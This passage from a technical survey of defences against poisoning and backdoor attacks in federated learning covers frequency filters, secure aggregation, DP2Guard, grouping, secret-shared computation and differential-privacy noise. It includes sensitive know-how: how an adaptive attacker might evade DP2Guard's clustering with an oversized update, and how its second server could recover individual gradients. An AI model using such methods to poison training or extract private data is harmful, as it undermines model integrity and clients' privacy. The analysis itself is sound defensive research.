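FreqFed's experiments include two other adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker's training objective penalised differences from honest models in the low frequencies. In the other, all malicious clients sent nearly the same model, hoping to form the largest cluster. FreqFed reduced the success rate of both backdoors to 0%. The table for the first attack covers only one setting, with a weight of 0.3 on the penalty and 0.7 on the attacker's ordinary training goals, so a stronger penalty might have made the attack more successful.

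Later frequency methods leave the same question open. Anusuya and Renuka (2026), in *An Approach Utilizing Frequency Analysis to Counteract Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe existing frequency-based defences as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that mimic honest updates. Their method keeps the five largest coefficients and ignores their signs, so reversing every sign in an update leaves its features unchanged. They tested it on 11 MNIST clients, up to three of them malicious, with no backdoor or adaptive attack. The malicious clients' models had accuracies of 60% to 64%, compared with over 97% for the honest ones, so the attacks were far from subtle. *FLAegis* (2025) instead uses a Fourier transform in its aggregation rule, to limit the influence of any malicious clients that its earlier clustering step missed.

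## Checking updates that the server may not see

The defences described so far need each client's individual update, but an update can expose the client's training data. A curious server can sometimes reconstruct training images from gradients alone, so many systems hide individual updates from the server. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020) points out that the server must compare updates with one another to remove outliers, but privacy requires that it never see them.

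### Why the sum is not enough

Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any of them. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose client A's update is (1, 2), client B's is (3, 2), and their mask is (50, −20). The server receives (51, −18) and (−47, 22), which add up to (4, 4), the sum of the true updates. Real protocols use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so a masked update reveals nothing by itself.

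Many other pairs of updates have the same sum:

| Client A | Client B | Sum | Variance along first axis | Variance along second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (3, 2) | (4, 4) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (4, 4) | 0 | 1 |
| (−8, 2) | (12, 2) | (4, 4) | 100 | 0 |

The top direction differs between the first two rows, and the top eigenvalue is 100 times as large in the third. A server that has only the sum can't tell these cases apart.

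Clients could also submit the pairwise products of their updates' coordinates for secure summing, which would let the server compute the covariance. But an update with a million parameters has about 500 billion such products, and a malicious client could send products that don't match its update. The covariance also wouldn't show which clients to remove.

### DP2Guard: splitting updates between two servers

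Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Guard*, divide the work between two servers. Each round has six steps:

1. Each client splits its gradient into two random-looking parts that add up to it, and sends one part to each server.
2. Server 1 subtracts the average of its parts from each one and passes the results to server 2.
3. Server 2 centres its own parts in the same way and adds the two sets together. The random numbers cancel, leaving each client's gradient minus the average gradient.
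4. Server 2 computes each client's outlier score along the top direction, and its median cosine similarity to the other clients.
5. It uses these two numbers to sort the clients into two clusters. If the clusters are well separated, it treats the smaller one as malicious. Otherwise, it accepts everyone.
6. It multiplies each client's old trust score by 0.7 and adds 0.3 times a new rating, which is lower for clients far from the centre of the honest cluster. Both servers use the trust scores to weight their parts, and the sum of their results is the aggregate. A blockchain records the weights and the aggregate.

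Unlike Divide-and-Conquer (DnC), the method doesn't require the number of malicious clients as an input, and it can keep all clients when nobody attacks. It assumes that more than half the clients are honest and that both servers follow the protocol without colluding.

#### What each server learns

Han and colleagues claim that neither server alone can learn anything about an individual gradient. This holds for server 1, but server 2 can recover every gradient exactly. Suppose two clients have gradients of 1 and 3, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. After step 3, server 2 holds −1 and 1, whose weighted sum is 0.5. The published aggregate is 2.5. The difference, 2, is the unweighted average of the gradients, and adding it to −1 and 1 gives back 1 and 3. The calculation works for any number of clients because the weights add up to one.

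The security proof does not cover this problem because it replaces the vectors from server 1 with random ones. In the real protocol, server 2 adds those vectors to its own and obtains the true centred gradients. Han and colleagues also tested an attack that reconstructs images from gradients. It recovered recognisable images under plain averaging and only noise under DP2Guard. But an attacker with server 2's information could first recover the gradients and then run the same attack on them.

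Server 2 needs only the inner products between the centred gradients, which for 50 clients fit in a 50 × 50 table. The servers would learn much less if they computed this table without exchanging gradients, but the computation would take more resources.

#### Cost and results

DP2Guard has low overhead because it uses no encryption. Each client sends two vectors instead of one, and the running time stayed close to that of plain averaging as the number of clients rose from 50 to 200.

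The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 40% of them malicious.

| Attack | DnC, similar data | DP2Guard, similar data | DnC, dissimilar data | DP2Guard, dissimilar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 71.8% | 72.4% | 65.0% | 66.4% |
| Fang | 66.5% | 71.0% | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| Min-Max | 69.1% | 72.2% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Min-Sum | 69.4% | 72.7% | 62.4% | 66.2% |

With 40% of clients malicious, DP2Guard also had the highest accuracy of the six methods in every test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. But none of the attacks was designed to defeat it. The outlier score has no upper limit, while cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, and the method doesn't rescale them before clustering. A single malicious client could therefore send a huge update and probably end up in a cluster of its own, leaving the other attackers in the larger cluster that the server accepts.

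It is also unclear whether the server fully excludes the clients it rejects. Han and colleagues describe them as excluded, but the formula for the aggregate includes every client, weighted by trust. Under that formula, a fully trusted client that turned malicious would keep about 70% of its trust score in its first round of attack. When Han and colleagues raised the weight on the old trust score from 0.7 to 0.9, malicious clients stayed trusted for longer and accuracy reached only 70.2%. This suggests rejected clients keep some influence.

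### Checking the averages of small groups

A single server can combine secure aggregation with spectral filtering by grouping clients. *Towards Bidirectional Protection in Federated Learning* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2020) splits the clients into random groups, uses secure aggregation within each group, and filters the group averages. Larger groups hide each client's update better, but one malicious client can contaminate a whole group, as with bucketing. The guarantee requires more than 12 groups per malicious client, so with groups of ten it holds only if fewer than one client in 120 is malicious.

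The test with dissimilar data falls far outside that guarantee. It split 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, into 25 groups of four, so about nine groups contained an attacker on average. Even so, on MNIST, grouping raised accuracy under the Fang attack on Krum from 81.0% to 93.0% and cut the success rate of one targeted attack from 100% to 40%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to averaging, which makes the groups more alike than individual clients. Their mathematical argument requires groups much larger than the number of different kinds of client. In this experiment, each client held three of the ten digits, which allows 120 combinations, and each group had four members. The explanation is still plausible, since averaging even four clients removes some of their differences. When clients held similar data, grouping reduced accuracy under the same attack from 96.9% to 94.9%.

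Changing the groups every round could weaken privacy. If clients' updates hardly changed between rounds, five rounds with 25 sums each could give the server enough equations to solve for all 100 updates. Real updates do change, so the server would get only estimates.

### Computing on hidden updates

Servers can also run the whole check on secret shares, without reconstructing any individual update. As in DP2Guard, each server holds a random-looking part of every number. The servers can add hidden numbers without communicating, but must exchange messages to multiply them. Division and square roots take enough work that *FLVoogd* (Tian, 2022) uses a clustering defence designed to avoid them.

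*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports computing time and traffic for two servers, 32 clients and a neural network with 11 million parameters. A private version of FLAME took 14,840 seconds per round, about four hours, mostly to compute distances between updates. Using random projection to shorten each update to 2,332 numbers reduced the time to about 133 seconds and the traffic from about 17,000 gigabytes to less than 4.

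The servers can do this projection using only addition and subtraction, because the random matrix is public and every entry is 1 or −1. Principal component analysis would be much slower, because its directions depend on the updates and must stay hidden too, so the servers would have to multiply hidden values at every step.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test a spectral rule, but the distances they compute contain all the information one needs. If Dᵢⱼ is the distance between updates i and j, the inner product of the two centred updates is

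−½(Dᵢⱼ² − rᵢ − rⱼ + g),

where rᵢ is the average squared distance from update i to all the updates, including itself, and g is the average of these values over all clients. For A and B in the five-client example, this is −½(4 − 13.8 − 9.8 + 17.6) = 1, the same as in the earlier matrix of inner products. That matrix is all the server needs for repeated filtering.

According to *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026), the system in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* already lets its server read the distances between clients' updates. The system could therefore run a spectral filter without exposing anything more, although the distances themselves may show which clients have similar data.

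The number of pairwise distances grows with the square of the number of clients, to about 70 million for 11,850 clients. Touat and colleagues consider spectral filtering too demanding for secure computation and use an approximate median instead. Small committees of participants count how many values lie below a trial number, use the count to halve the range that contains the median, and repeat. Even with this method, in a network of 1,000 participants, 10% of them malicious, the busiest participant would have to send and receive up to 392 gigabytes to find the median of a single coordinate.

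Other systems protect against dishonest servers or incorrect calculations. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) clusters secret-shared updates across several servers, a minority of which may be malicious. A round of training on CIFAR-10 took 48 seconds and 5.9 gigabytes of traffic, compared with 24 seconds and 0.8 gigabytes for ordinary federated learning. *ByzSFL* (2025) checks the weight given to each client's update in the aggregate using zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs.

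### How privacy noise hides attackers

Even if nobody sees the individual updates, the trained model can leak information about the training data. Differential privacy limits this leakage by adding random noise. In the version that protects whole clients, adding or removing one client's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^B, apart from a small allowance. B is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget requires more noise.

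Clients that don't trust the server must add the noise before they send their updates, which makes attacks harder to detect. Suppose that 20% of clients are malicious and honest updates have a variance of 1 in every direction. Noise with a variance of 8 raises this to 9, so the server must accept a top eigenvalue of 9. The limit on the bias, given by the inequality between bias and variance, then rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Attackers who send identical updates without noise can cause a bias of 0.67 without raising the overall variance above that of honest updates, compared with 0.22 when honest clients add no noise.

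Real amounts of noise can be much larger. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, trained a network with 431,080 parameters on MNIST for 30 rounds and limited each gradient to a length of 2.25. For a privacy budget of 9, under their formula, each client would have to add noise with a typical length of about 11,000.

Touat and colleagues found that adding noise at a different stage can reverse the ranking of two defences. They first tested inner-product manipulation on MNIST without noise, with very dissimilar data across clients and a quarter of the clients malicious. A spectral filter called CAF reached 97% accuracy, while their median reached 18%. They then tested the same attack with 11,850 clients and a privacy budget of 100. When each client added its own noise, CAF reached 16.0% and an ordinary median about 10%.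 Their system, which adds noise during aggregation, reached 63.1%.

#### Noise that cancels between clients

CAF comes from Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, who combine it with noise that partly cancels. Each pair of clients uses a shared secret random seed to generate the same noise, which one client adds and the other subtracts, as with the masks in secure aggregation. Clients can also add a little independent noise, which stays in the average and protects the model.

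Each update still carries about as much noise as it would if clients added noise independently, so attackers are no easier to detect, but most of the noise cancels when the server averages the updates. If the server removes a client, however, the noise that client shared with the others remains in the average.

CAF filters repeatedly until the total weight falls below n − 2f, where f is the maximum number of malicious clients, then returns the average from the pass with the smallest top eigenvalue. It uses no variance threshold, so the server doesn't need to estimate the honest variance from clean updates, which would be hard to obtain privately. When 20% of clients are malicious, the bias along the top direction is provably at most about 1.6 times the honest standard deviation in that direction.

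When 5 of 100 clients used the LIE attack, the method reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST. Plain averaging did equally well when there were no attackers and a trusted server added the noise. When clients added noise independently, plain averaging reached about 30% at best. But the method's formal privacy guarantee is very weak, because the privacy budgets were at least 26.4, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of at least 290 billion.

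### The trade-off between privacy, robustness and accuracy

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, prove that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the server is curious. They protect individual records instead of whole clients. If each client has m records and G² limits the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean, the training error must be at least of order

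d/(B²nm²) + f/(nB²m²) + fG²/n,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Privacy alone causes the d/(B²nm²) term, and malicious clients alone cause the fG²/n term. The middle term is the extra cost of protecting against both.

That extra error is f/d times the error from privacy alone, which makes it 50,000 times smaller for 20 malicious clients and a million parameters. Keeping it this small requires an aggregation rule whose error depends on the variance along the top direction. The error bounds for the median and similar rules depend on the total variance instead. Privacy noise has the same variance in every direction, so its total variance is d times its variance along any one direction. This multiplies the bound on the extra error by d, making it 20 times the error from privacy alone in this example. Privacy noise therefore makes attacks harder for a spectral rule to detect, but it weakens the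 guarantees of coordinate-wise rules even more.

The rule that Allouah and colleagues use to match their lower bound is impractical. It examines every possible group of n − f clients and averages the group with the smallest top eigenvalue. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups. CAF has a guarantee of the same form and needs at most 2f passes.

The extra penalty arises because clients' data must be kept private from the server. Allouah and colleagues note that privacy and robustness can help each other when clients can trust the server and privacy only requires that the published model not reveal their data. Both require that no small group of clients has much influence on the result.
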